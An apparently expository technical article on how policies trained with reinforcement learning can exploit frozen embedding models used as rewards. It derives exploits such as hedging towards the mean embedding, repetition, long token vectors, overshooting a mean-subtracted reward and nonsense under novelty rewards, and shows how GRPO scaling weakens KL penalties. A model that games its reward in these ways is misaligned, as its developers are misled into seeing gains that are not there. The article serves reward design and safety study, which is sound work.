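# How policies exploit the geometry of frozen embedding models used as rewards

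## How an embedding model becomes part of a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score arithmetic or code, but translations, explanations and pictures are harder to check, so a common approach is to score them with an embedding model. This is a neural network that turns a text or an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and tends to place items with similar meanings close together. The reward is computed from these vectors, for instance from the angle between the output's vector and that of a known good answer. This reward depends on the layout of the vector space as well as on meaning, so a model in training can sometimes raise it without doing the task any better.

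### From text to vector

The network that produces the vectors is an encoder, and the vector it assigns to an item is that item's embedding. *EmbeddingGemma* (Vera, Dua et al., 2025) describes a typical recent encoder, a 308-million-parameter model from Google. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Twenty-four transformer layers then produce one vector of 768 numbers per token, mixing in information from the whole text, so that "bank" gets a different vector in a text about rivers than in one about loans. A step called pooling combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, which EmbeddingGemma does by averaging them. Two further linear maps expand this average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768, so the embedding has the same size regardless of the text's length.

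Other encoders pool differently. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tested three methods for *Sentence-BERT*, an early and influential sentence encoder: averaging the token vectors, taking the largest value in each dimension, and using the vector of a special first token. They made averaging the default. The Qwen3 encoders append an end-of-text marker and use only its vector (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*). Averaging gives every token's vector equal weight, so a word that occurs fifty times contributes fifty vectors.

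Pooling a language model's outputs into one vector does not by itself place sentences with similar meanings close together. Reimers and Gurevych averaged the outputs of BERT, a language model that had not been trained to compare sentences, and compared the similarities between the resulting vectors with human ratings on seven datasets. The rank correlation averaged 0.55, worse than the 0.61 from averaging older, context-free word vectors. Training BERT on labelled sentence pairs raised the average to 0.75.

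Current encoders mostly get this training in contrastive form. Each batch holds pairs that belong together, such as a question $q_i$ and a passage $p_i$ that answers it, and the basic loss for one pair is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(q_i,p_j)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is a similarity and $\tau$ a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss falls when a question moves towards its own passage and away from the other passages in the batch. It is a relative requirement: nothing in it fixes what a similarity of 0.7 should mean, and nothing in it concerns kinds of text that never turn up in a batch. EmbeddingGemma's training adds a term that spreads the vectors out, a counterweight to anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions.

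### Dot product, norm and cosine similarity

Take two vectors in the plane, $a=(3,4)$ and $b=(4,3)$. Their dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

$$a\cdot b = 3\times 4 + 4\times 3 = 24.$$

The norm of a vector is its length, $\|a\|=\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and $\|b\|$ is 5 as well. Cosine similarity is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{24}{25}=0.96.$$

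Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Doubling $a$ to $(6,8)$ doubles its dot product with $b$ to 48 and increases its straight-line distance to $b$ from 1.41 to 5.39, but the cosine stays at 0.96. This is because cosine similarity depends only on direction, while the dot product and distance also depend on length. If the designer first scales all vectors to length one, the squared distance equals $2-2\cos(a,b)$ and all three measures rank outputs identically.

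### Policies, GRPO and the KL penalty

The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi$. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. For a language model, the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's weights.

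A training step samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored better than expected. The surplus over the expected score is the advantage $A$. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, state the rule as a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]\propto \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The update makes outputs with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. The encoder affects the update only through the score. No gradient flows back through the encoder to the policy, so a flaw in the encoder can affect training only after the policy has sampled an output that scores higher because of the flaw.

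GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a popular way to compute the advantage, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four answers earn cosine similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.70. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and it would give the same advantages if the gaps were a tenth as large. This matters for embedding rewards because similarities often fall in a narrow range, and GRPO turns a difference in the second or third decimal place into a full-sized training signal whether or not that difference reflects meaning.

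A KL penalty is a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of its starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The weight $\beta$ varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the total drift grow. The penalty increases with distance from the starting model, whether or not the change improves the answers. It is large for strings of gibberish and small for bland, generic sentences, which the starting model already produces readily.

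### The forms an embedding reward takes

Write $f(y)$ for the embedding of an output. The commonest reward is similarity to a reference text $y^*$, a human-written or otherwise known-good answer:

$$R=\cos\big(f(y),f(y^*)\big).$$

Designers often reshape the cosine similarity before using it as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Tibetan headlines and translate between Tibetan and Chinese. They give no reward below a threshold and rescale the remaining range to run from 0 to 1. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, sets negative cosines to zero and raises the rest to a power, so that near-perfect matches count for more. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines the cosine with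 checks on factual consistency and named entities, then uses a cut-off to turn the total into +1 or −1.

BERTScore skips pooling and compares token by token. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it for evaluation. With all token vectors scaled to length one, recall matches each reference token $x_i$ to its most similar output token $\hat x_j$ and averages over the reference:

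$$\text{Recall}=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; x_i\cdot \hat x_j .$$

Precision does the same starting from the output's tokens, and the usual score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. The raw scores fall in a limited range, so the designers subtract a baseline, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and rescale. This adjustment makes the scores easier to read without changing their ranking. It cancels out under GRPO if BERTScore is the only reward.

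For pictures, the usual encoder is CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that share a vector space. Its contrastive training used 400 million images with their captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, score a caption embedding $c$ against an image embedding $v$ by

$$R = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(c,v),\,0\big).$$

The factor of 2.5 is there because the observed cosines ranged only from about 0 to about 0.4, even for good captions. When the policy generates images rather than captions, the prompt takes the caption's place.

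Novelty rewards reverse the sign. Hu and colleagues keep a memory $M$ of embeddings of earlier answers to the same prompt, plus the other answers in the current group, and pay

$$R = 1-\max_{z\in M}\cos\big(f(y),z\big),$$

but only for correct answers, so that the policy earns nothing for being wrong in new ways. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, blend the highest similarity with the average similarity inside a group of answers.

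A robot or game-playing agent can earn a reward for approaching a goal. With $s$ the current camera image and $g$ an image of the desired end state, the reward is the negative distance

$$R=-\|f(s)-f(g)\|.$$

Finally, some scores keep the length of the vector, as a raw norm or as an unnormalised dot product with some fixed vector $v$:

$$R=\|f(y)\|\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=f(y)\cdot v=\|f(y)\|\,\|v\|\cos\big(f(y),v\big).$$

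*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) uses both a norm and a dot product. A small network predicts a language model's internal vector. The norm of the prediction error measures novelty, and a dot product with that error vector shifts the token probabilities during generation.

### Why designers choose them

The first reason to use an embedding model as a reward is that it saves time and money, since it needs no human raters and no separately trained reward model. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam. They considered using a large language model as judge but found it slow, expensive and prone to favour wordy answers. A small encoder needs only one pass per text, and the reference embeddings are computed only once. Hessel and colleagues scored roughly 4,000 image–caption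 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card.

An embedding reward also gives partial credit. A weak model learns almost nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, because when every answer in a group fails, they all get the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the group's advantages are then zero, so it contributes nothing to the update. Cosine similarity nearly always differs a little from answer to answer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) notes that the quality of open-ended writing lies on a spectrum, which suits a graded score.

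Older automatic metrics count shared words, so they score paraphrases too low. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". Two standard word-matching metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", while a good encoder scores the paraphrase higher.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports avoiding neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies learned to exploit them during large-scale training. The same risk may apply to an embedding model, which is also a neural scorer even though it wasn't trained as a reward model. Plashchinsky concedes that generic or templated answers may score well under an embedding-based reward.

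### What freezing the encoder changes

In nearly all these designs the encoder is frozen: its weights do not change while the policy trains against it. For a fixed reference text, the target therefore stands still, and a given output earns the same reward at step 10 as at step 10,000. That makes training more stable and reward curves comparable over time. (Novelty rewards are a partial exception, since the encoder stays fixed while the memory of past outputs grows.)

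Freezing an encoder also preserves its errors. If it overrates some kind of text, it will do so throughout training, and the policy may come to produce mostly that kind. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes the same danger for rewards learned from human annotations, which can perform well on their own training data and still give high scores to undesirable patterns that reinforcement learning then amplifies. *DeepSeekMath* describes an alternative to freezing, in which the developers keep retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, because an old reward model may no longer suffice for a policy that has changed.

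Freezing the embedding model also fixes which texts get the same or nearly the same vector. Some overlap is unavoidable because there are vastly more possible texts than clearly distinct positions in the space. The evaluation in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) cuts every response off after 8,192 tokens before encoding it, so two responses that differ only after that point get identical embeddings. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe such many-to-one scoring as a general source of problems, giving the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that earn the same score. Designers cannot simply remove the overlap, because the reward can accept paraphrases only if the model gives them nearly the same vector, but some bad answers also get vectors close to those of good ones.

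### Exploitation, improvement and collapse

Exploitation is a rise in the embedding reward without a rise in the quality the designer wanted. This is somewhat broader than Wang and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which requires quality to get worse, because it includes cases where quality stays flat. In the Tibetan project, for example, the encoder is multilingual, so an answer that mixes languages could score well. Zhang and colleagues added a separate check on the script to rule this out.

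Reward can rise because output quality is improving or because the policy is exploiting the encoder, and the reward curve looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart takes a second measurement that does not use the same encoder, such as human ratings or a task with checkable answers. A single run can also contain both, with real gains early on and exploitation later.

Training collapse is different again because the reward falls as the policy degenerates. This usually indicates a fault in the optimisation, such as too high a learning rate. Some researchers also use "collapse" for a loss of variety. Zhou and colleagues describe training in which accuracy on a single try rises while the chance that at least one of sixteen tries is correct falls. The reward need not fall in such cases, and whether they count as exploitation depends on whether the designer wanted variety.

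### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical derivation holds for every encoder that meets its assumptions. It can prove that lengthening a vector raises a positive dot product, but not that any readable text has the longer vector, or that a policy would find such a text. Measurements provide some of the missing information by recording where a particular encoder places real texts, for example how similar unrelated sentences are or whether some embeddings are hubs, which are near neighbours of unusually many others. Those results are established only for the encoder and texts measured.

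Direct search finds actual inputs with distorted scores, which proves that they exist. But a policy might not find the same inputs, because the search may have used the encoder's gradients or accepted strings that a policy under a KL penalty would almost never sample. A public competition scored by embedding similarity shows what motivated people find under fixed rules and with a limited number of attempts. These people know the metric and reason about it, while a policy may do neither.

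To learn what a policy does under an embedding reward, researchers have to train it on that reward and measure the quality of its outputs separately. A run that shows no exploitation is weaker evidence about the reward than one that does, because a larger $\beta$, fewer steps or a small group of samples may have kept the policy from producing the outputs that the encoder overrates.

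## What the mathematics of similarity scores allows

A reward formula determines which vectors would score highest, and the best-scoring vector is often not the embedding of a good answer. The algebra assumes that the policy can pick any vector, so it doesn't show whether any text has a high-scoring embedding.

### Aiming for the average

A policy rarely knows the reference text. The prompt narrows down the topic and perhaps the format, but many different references would still fit. Let the reference's embedding be a unit vector $r$ that varies around a mean $\mu=\mathbb{E}[r]$. An output with unit embedding $u$ then earns on average

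$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot r]=u\cdot\mu .$$

The expected score $u\cdot\mu$ is largest when $u$ points the same way as $\mu$. An unsure policy therefore does best with the mean direction, $\hat\mu=\mu/\|\mu\|$, which earns $\|\mu\|$ on average. *TRACE* (2024), a method for attributing generated text to its sources, includes a short proof of the same fact, which it uses to choose one vector to represent a cluster. Dhillon and Modha, in *Concept Decompositions for Large Sparse Text Data using Clustering*, had already used the unit-length average to represent groups of documents.

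How much a policy can gain from contentless text depends on how similar unrelated texts are. For two independent references $r$ and $r'$, the average of $r\cdot r'$ is $\|\mu\|^2$, so if unrelated texts have an average cosine of $s$, a text at the mean direction scores $\sqrt{s}$ on average. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves the exact version for a finite set of vectors. With $s=0.64$, an ordinary text on the wrong subject averages 0.64 and a contentless text at the mean direction averages 0.80. Some designers raise the cosine to a power, and the organisers of a public contest in recovering hidden prompts cubed it. Cubing turns these two scores into 0.26 and 0.51, so the contentless text scores almost twice as high as the text on the wrong subject.

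Whether the policy gains by hedging depends on how well it can guess. Take a simple space in which every reference has the form

$$r_i=0.8\,\hat\mu+0.6\,e_i,$$

where the $e_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to $\hat\mu$ and to one another. Any two references then have a cosine of exactly 0.64, and each has a cosine of 0.80 with $\hat\mu$. Suppose the policy hits the reference exactly with probability $p$ and otherwise lands on an unrelated text. It averages $p+0.64(1-p)$, which beats 0.80 only if $p$ is above 0.44. In general the break-even point is $\sqrt{s}/(1+\sqrt{s})$. Cubing lowers it here from 0.44 to 0.34, since a perfect match keeps its full value while everything else shrinks, so a power makes blandness pay better than error but also makes a good guess more worthwhile. A compromise can beat both. At $p=0.5$ the guess averages 0.82 and the mean direction 0.80, but the best vector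 between them averages 0.85.

The best hedge is an answer whose embedding aligns with the mean of the references that would fit the prompt. If those references have an average cosine of 0.81 with one another, the best hedge is a generic answer on the right topic, and its average cosine with them is 0.90. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, reach the same result for attacks on search systems, where the best single passage for many queries is the one most aligned with the average query embedding.

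A text might get near the mean direction by touching on many subjects. If an encoder gave each text the average of its sentences' vectors, a text of ten unrelated sentences in the simple space would have a cosine of 0.97 with $\hat\mu$ and an average cosine of 0.78 with a new reference, close to the ceiling of 0.80. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that averaging each vector with randomly chosen others pulls the whole set towards its overall mean, and that the pull is stronger when more vectors go into each average. Real encoders don't literally average sentence vectors, but when Gao and colleagues encoded groups of ten sentences from scientific papers as single texts, the more varied groups were further from their own sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

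The amount a policy can gain by aligning its output with the mean direction also varies a lot between encoders. In a space with no preferred direction, two random vectors of 768 numbers typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the policy can gain almost nothing. Gao and colleagues found average similarities between sentences of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 in three popular encoders, which would give the mean direction an average similarity to those sentences of between 0.45 and 0.89. These encoders perform about equally well on ordinary tasks, so a designer can't use a good benchmark score to judge how much a policy could gain. Actual inputs may not line up with the exact mean direction, so *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) uses it only as a hypothetical upper bound.

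### Subtracting similarity to the mean

An obvious repair is to subtract what a contentless text would earn. Pappone and colleagues did this for their exam explanations, which all had high similarities to one another. They averaged the embeddings of a sample from the dataset and subtracted each output's cosine with that average. In the notation above,

$$R=\cos(u,r)-\cos(u,\hat\mu)=u\cdot(r-\hat\mu).$$

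In the simple space the contentless text now scores $0.80-1=-0.20$, slightly worse than the −0.16 of an unrelated text, so the reward for blandness is gone. An exact copy of the reference scores $1-0.80=0.20$. But the copy is no longer the best possible output. The reward is a dot product with $r-\hat\mu$, so the best unit vector points along that difference and scores

$$\|r-\hat\mu\|=\sqrt{2-2\times0.80}\approx0.63 .$$

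This vector has a cosine of 0.32 with the reference, half that of an unrelated text. The optimum lies past the reference, in the direction away from what texts have in common.

That point has a negative cosine with the mean direction, so no ordinary text is close to it. But a policy can raise its score by moving only part of the way there. Starting from the reference, reducing the share of the mean direction from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the score from 0.20 to 0.29, while the plain cosine with the reference is still 0.99. A text might achieve this by packing in the reference's distinctive terms and dropping the ordinary prose around them. A simple check for overshoot is to score the reference text with the same formula and inspect any output that scores higher.

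The subtraction also reverses the incentive for a policy with no information about the reference. Its expected reward is $(0.80-1)\,u\cdot\hat\mu$, which rises as it moves away from the mean direction. A text exactly opposite to $\hat\mu$ would score 0.20 against every reference, as much as a perfect copy. This happens because the cosine scales the average embedding up to length one, so the formula subtracts more than the similarity a contentless text gets on average. Using the dot product $u\cdot\mu$ instead keeps the mean at its length of 0.80 and gives any text chosen without information about the reference an expected reward of zero. The overshoot remains, since a perfect copy then scores 0.36 and the best vector 0.60.

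Centring, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ from both embeddings before taking their cosine, works better in theory. A unit vector can then score the maximum of 1 only if it equals the reference, and the contentless text scores zero. But texts near the mean have very short centred vectors, so small changes of wording can greatly change their direction.

### Repetition under averaging

The simplest encoders store one fixed vector per word and average them. If a text has word vectors $w_1,\dots,w_n$, then $k$ copies of it have the average

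$$\frac{k\,(w_1+\dots+w_n)}{kn}=\frac{w_1+\dots+w_n}{n}.$$

If an embedding is the average of fixed word vectors, repeating a translation ten times changes neither its embedding nor its cosine similarity with any reference. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) states the general rule that an average preserves the proportions of its inputs but not their number. An average also loses their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector.

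This reward neither favours nor penalises the repeated version, so a policy can drift towards repetition for other reasons. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, used an encoder of this type to train translation models and added a length penalty after seeing long, repetitive outputs.

Repeating selected words can raise the score. Suppose a text has two words whose unit vectors $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, and the reference vector points along $2a+b$. Using each word once gives a cosine of 0.95, and using the first word twice raises it to exactly 1. A policy with the right vocabulary can therefore tune its score by adjusting how often each word appears, even if the text is ungrammatical.

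Modern encoders are transformers, whose token vectors depend on context, so the exact result only partly carries over. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) points out that a transformer layer without position information gives the same output for a text and its doubled copy, because attention also averages. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of "10" and "1100", which get identical representations if the model has no position information and every token can attend to every other. Encoders normally include position information, which breaks the equality, so how far the vector moves when a text is repeated has to be measured.

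### Long token vectors

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the final vector but not the lengths of the token vectors that went into it. Write each token vector $h_t$ as its norm times a unit direction $\hat h_t$. The embedding after averaging and scaling to length one is

$$f(y)=\frac{\sum_t \|h_t\|\,\hat h_t}{\big\|\sum_t \|h_t\|\,\hat h_t\big\|},$$

so each direction counts in proportion to its token's norm. Take two tokens at right angles with norms 3 and 1. Their sum has length $\sqrt{10}$, and its cosine is $3/\sqrt{10}=0.95$ with the longer token and 0.32 with the shorter. With equal norms both would be 0.71. A single long token has the same effect as three repetitions of a short one pointing the same way.

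Weighting tokens by their norm is often useful. *Word Rotator's Distance* (2020) treats the norm as a word's importance in the sentence, and *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) collects evidence that less informative words tend to have shorter vectors. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, trained an encoder to compare answers to a question and used each token's norm to measure how much the token bears on the answer. But the same weighting would let an irrelevant token with a long vector dominate the embedding. For example, suppose ten on-topic tokens share a direction and have norm 1, and one off-topic token is added at right angles to them. If the added token also has norm 1, the embedding's cosine with the topic direction stays above 0.99, but if it has norm 10, the cosine falls to 0.71.

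The effect requires token vectors with different norms. *LMK > CLS* (2026), which proposes a different pooling method, describes mean pooling as giving all tokens equal weight in typical encoders because those encoders keep token norms within bounds. If all token vectors have nearly the same norm, the exploit disappears and only repetition can change the weights.

A dot product or raw norm removes the need for any of this, since the length of the final vector counts directly. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that in theory a passage with a large enough norm would come out on top for any query. How a policy could lengthen its vector depends on the pooling. If $n$ token vectors have length one and an average cosine of $s$ with each other, then

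$$\|\text{sum}\|=\sqrt{n+n(n-1)s},\qquad \|\text{average}\|=\frac{\|\text{sum}\|}{n}.$$

With $s=0.25$ this gives:

| Tokens | Norm of the sum | Norm of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 51 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 0.50 |

Under sum pooling, a policy can raise the norm by writing more. Extra length slightly reduces the norm under mean pooling, but making the token vectors more alike raises it, because identical unit vectors have an average of norm 1. If each word has a fixed vector, the mean-pooled text's dot product with a fixed vector $v$ is the average of the words' own dot products with $v$. An average can't exceed its largest member, so no text can score higher than the single best-matching word, repeated any number of times.

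### Novelty in any direction

The mean direction $\hat\mu$ is a good choice for a policy guessing at a reference, but one of the worst under a novelty reward. With the reward $1-\max_z\cos(u,z)$ in the simple space and a memory of unrelated texts, a new ordinary text scores 0.36 and a text at the mean direction scores 0.20. A vector at right angles to everything in memory scores 1, and the vector opposite to $\hat\mu$ scores 1.80.

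A memory of 100 answers spans at most 100 of the 768 dimensions of a typical embedding, and a randomly chosen direction is nearly perpendicular to each answer's embedding. Moving away from the stored answers in almost any direction therefore leads to a reward close to 1, whether the text contains a new idea, an unusual format or a string of nonsense. If the reward uses the average similarity instead of the maximum, as one part of Zhou and colleagues' novelty score does, the vector with the highest reward points directly opposite the memory's mean direction.

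Hu and colleagues give the novelty reward only to correct answers, so nonsense that ends in a wrong answer can't earn it. The rule doesn't limit how a correct answer is written, so a correct solution with a strange digression could still receive the reward.

### How far a KL penalty lets the policy move

A high-scoring vector matters only if training can push the policy towards it. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal result of training has a closed form:

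$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Each output keeps its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the training objective turns it into

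$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is fixed, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

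Since $Z$ is at least $e^{R_{\min}/\beta}$, no output's probability can grow by more than

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/\beta}.$$

If the outputs of the starting model have cosines within a range of 0.2 and $\beta=0.05$, the largest possible factor is $e^4$, about 55. Multiplying the reward by four, as Pappone and colleagues did to spread their scores over the range from 0 to 1, is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by four. It raises the largest possible factor to $e^{16}$, about nine million.

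The bound also applies to a whole class of outputs, and it is more useful there because any single long text has a negligible starting probability. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are generic summaries that score at the top of the range, and everything else scores at the bottom. At the optimum, the generic summaries make up 36% of answers. With the reward multiplied by four, even a top-scoring kind of answer that the starting model produces once in a million tries would make up 90%.

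Actual training may stop well short of this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the exponential formula an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and its experiments reweight 8,192 sampled answers per prompt instead of training a policy. By the identity above, a policy falls short of the best achievable objective by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes. Sampling is the practical obstacle, because a run that draws 6,000 outputs has a 0.6% chance of drawing a one-in-a-million answer at least once, unless training makes that answer more common in some other way.

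### What dividing by the spread does

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so multiplying the similarity reward by four has no effect if it is the only reward. Pappone and colleagues added three other rewards, so the factor of four increased the weight of similarity relative to the rest.

If five answers in a group of six have a cosine of 0.800 and the sixth has 0.801, the sixth gets an advantage of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, the largest value possible in a group of six, and the others get −0.45. The sixth would get the same advantage if its cosine were 0.9.

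Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Pref-GRPO* that the size of the update is proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards in the group. When the rewards are close together, small differences between them therefore produce large updates. They call this an illusory advantage and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. Their evidence comes from reward models for images, but the same algebra applies to any score.

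The division also weakens the KL penalty. For large groups, the GRPO gradient (leaving aside its clipping of large updates) is

$$\frac1\sigma\nabla\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1\sigma\Big(\nabla\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\sigma\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big).$$

The effective penalty is $\beta\sigma$, so with $\beta=0.05$ and a spread $\sigma$ of 0.01 it is only 0.0005. In the extreme case where outputs come in two kinds whose rewards differ by $\delta$, the spread is at most $\delta/2$, so dividing by it makes the gap at least 2. At the optimum, the odds of the better-scoring kind have therefore grown by a factor of at least $e^{2/0.05}=e^{40}$, whatever the size of $\delta$.

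When answers in a group differ widely in quality, those differences account for most of the spread in scores, and a flaw worth 0.001 has little effect. Such flaws are more dangerous late in training, when the policy's answers to a prompt have become alike and small quirks of the encoder may account for most of the remaining variation.

*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with win rates. A second model compares the images in pairs, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This would help an embedding reward only if a different judge made the comparisons. Win rates computed from the same cosines rank the answers in the same order, so any answer that ranked high because of a flaw would still rank high.

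### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound on the KL optimum relies on a limited reward range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens without one. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ an error, and ask how often the starting model produces outputs with extreme errors. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential, that is, if

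$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0 .$$

Their central theorem is that under a heavy-tailed reward some policies have an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction copies the starting model almost always and, with a small probability $c/t$, picks an output whose reward is above $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average. The cost is roughly

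$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)} .$$

Suppose outputs with rewards above $t$ have probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, and the trained policy picks them with probability $c/t$, where $c=10$. These outputs then contribute at least 10 to its expected reward. At $t=1{,}000$, the trained policy picks them 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms). At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it picks them once in 100,000 tries, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If their probability under the reference policy were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would stay at about 10 nats however large $t$ became, because extreme outputs would be much rarer under that policy.

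Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a policy's average quality approaches the starting model's as the KL divergence between them goes to zero. A policy can therefore earn high reward at a tiny KL divergence without improving on the starting model. Their blog post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that such a policy would be difficult to tell apart from the starting model by watching its outputs. The post first said "impossible", but the wording changed after a commenter objected that training could hardly produce the policy without sampling some extreme outputs, which would stand out in the reward logs. The theorem shows only that these policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

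This result doesn't apply to cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1. When a reward is bounded, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average reward to the reward range times $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. For a range of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the limit is 0.014. Ordinary exploitation is still possible, as the rise in generic summaries from 1% to 36% illustrates.

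Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality is unbounded and independent of the error. An embedding reward is unlikely to meet the second condition, because the encoder's errors depend on what the text contains. In their example of how much this matters, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet selecting for ever higher reward brings average quality back to zero, because the highest rewards come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors.

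The formulas for raw norms and unnormalised dot products have no upper limit, so the theorem could apply to them. Whether it does depends on how quickly large values become rare. Under sum pooling, the norm grows in proportion to length, as the table above shows. If the starting model has a constant chance of stopping at each token, long outputs, and therefore large norms, are exponentially rare, so the tail is light. Many encoders also bound their token vectors. An encoder with a limited input length accepts only finitely many texts, so strictly speaking its score cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

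They looked for heavy tails in two learned reward models and mostly found light ones. For one model, they also searched for token sequences with high reward. The best sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not test embedding norms.

GRPO also limits the problem. In a group of six, an output with a reward of a million still gets an advantage of at most 2.24, so one extreme sample can't dominate an update by the size of its reward alone. Another remedy is to change the penalty. The blog post suggests capping how much more likely any action may become. A later note on its companion post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, reports a proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that limiting chi-squared divergence bounds the gap between reward and true quality, provided the two are sufficiently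 correlated under the starting model. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in each output's probability, so it rises sharply when rare outputs become much more common. The policy in the example above with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

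## Measurements of direction, norm, word frequency and length

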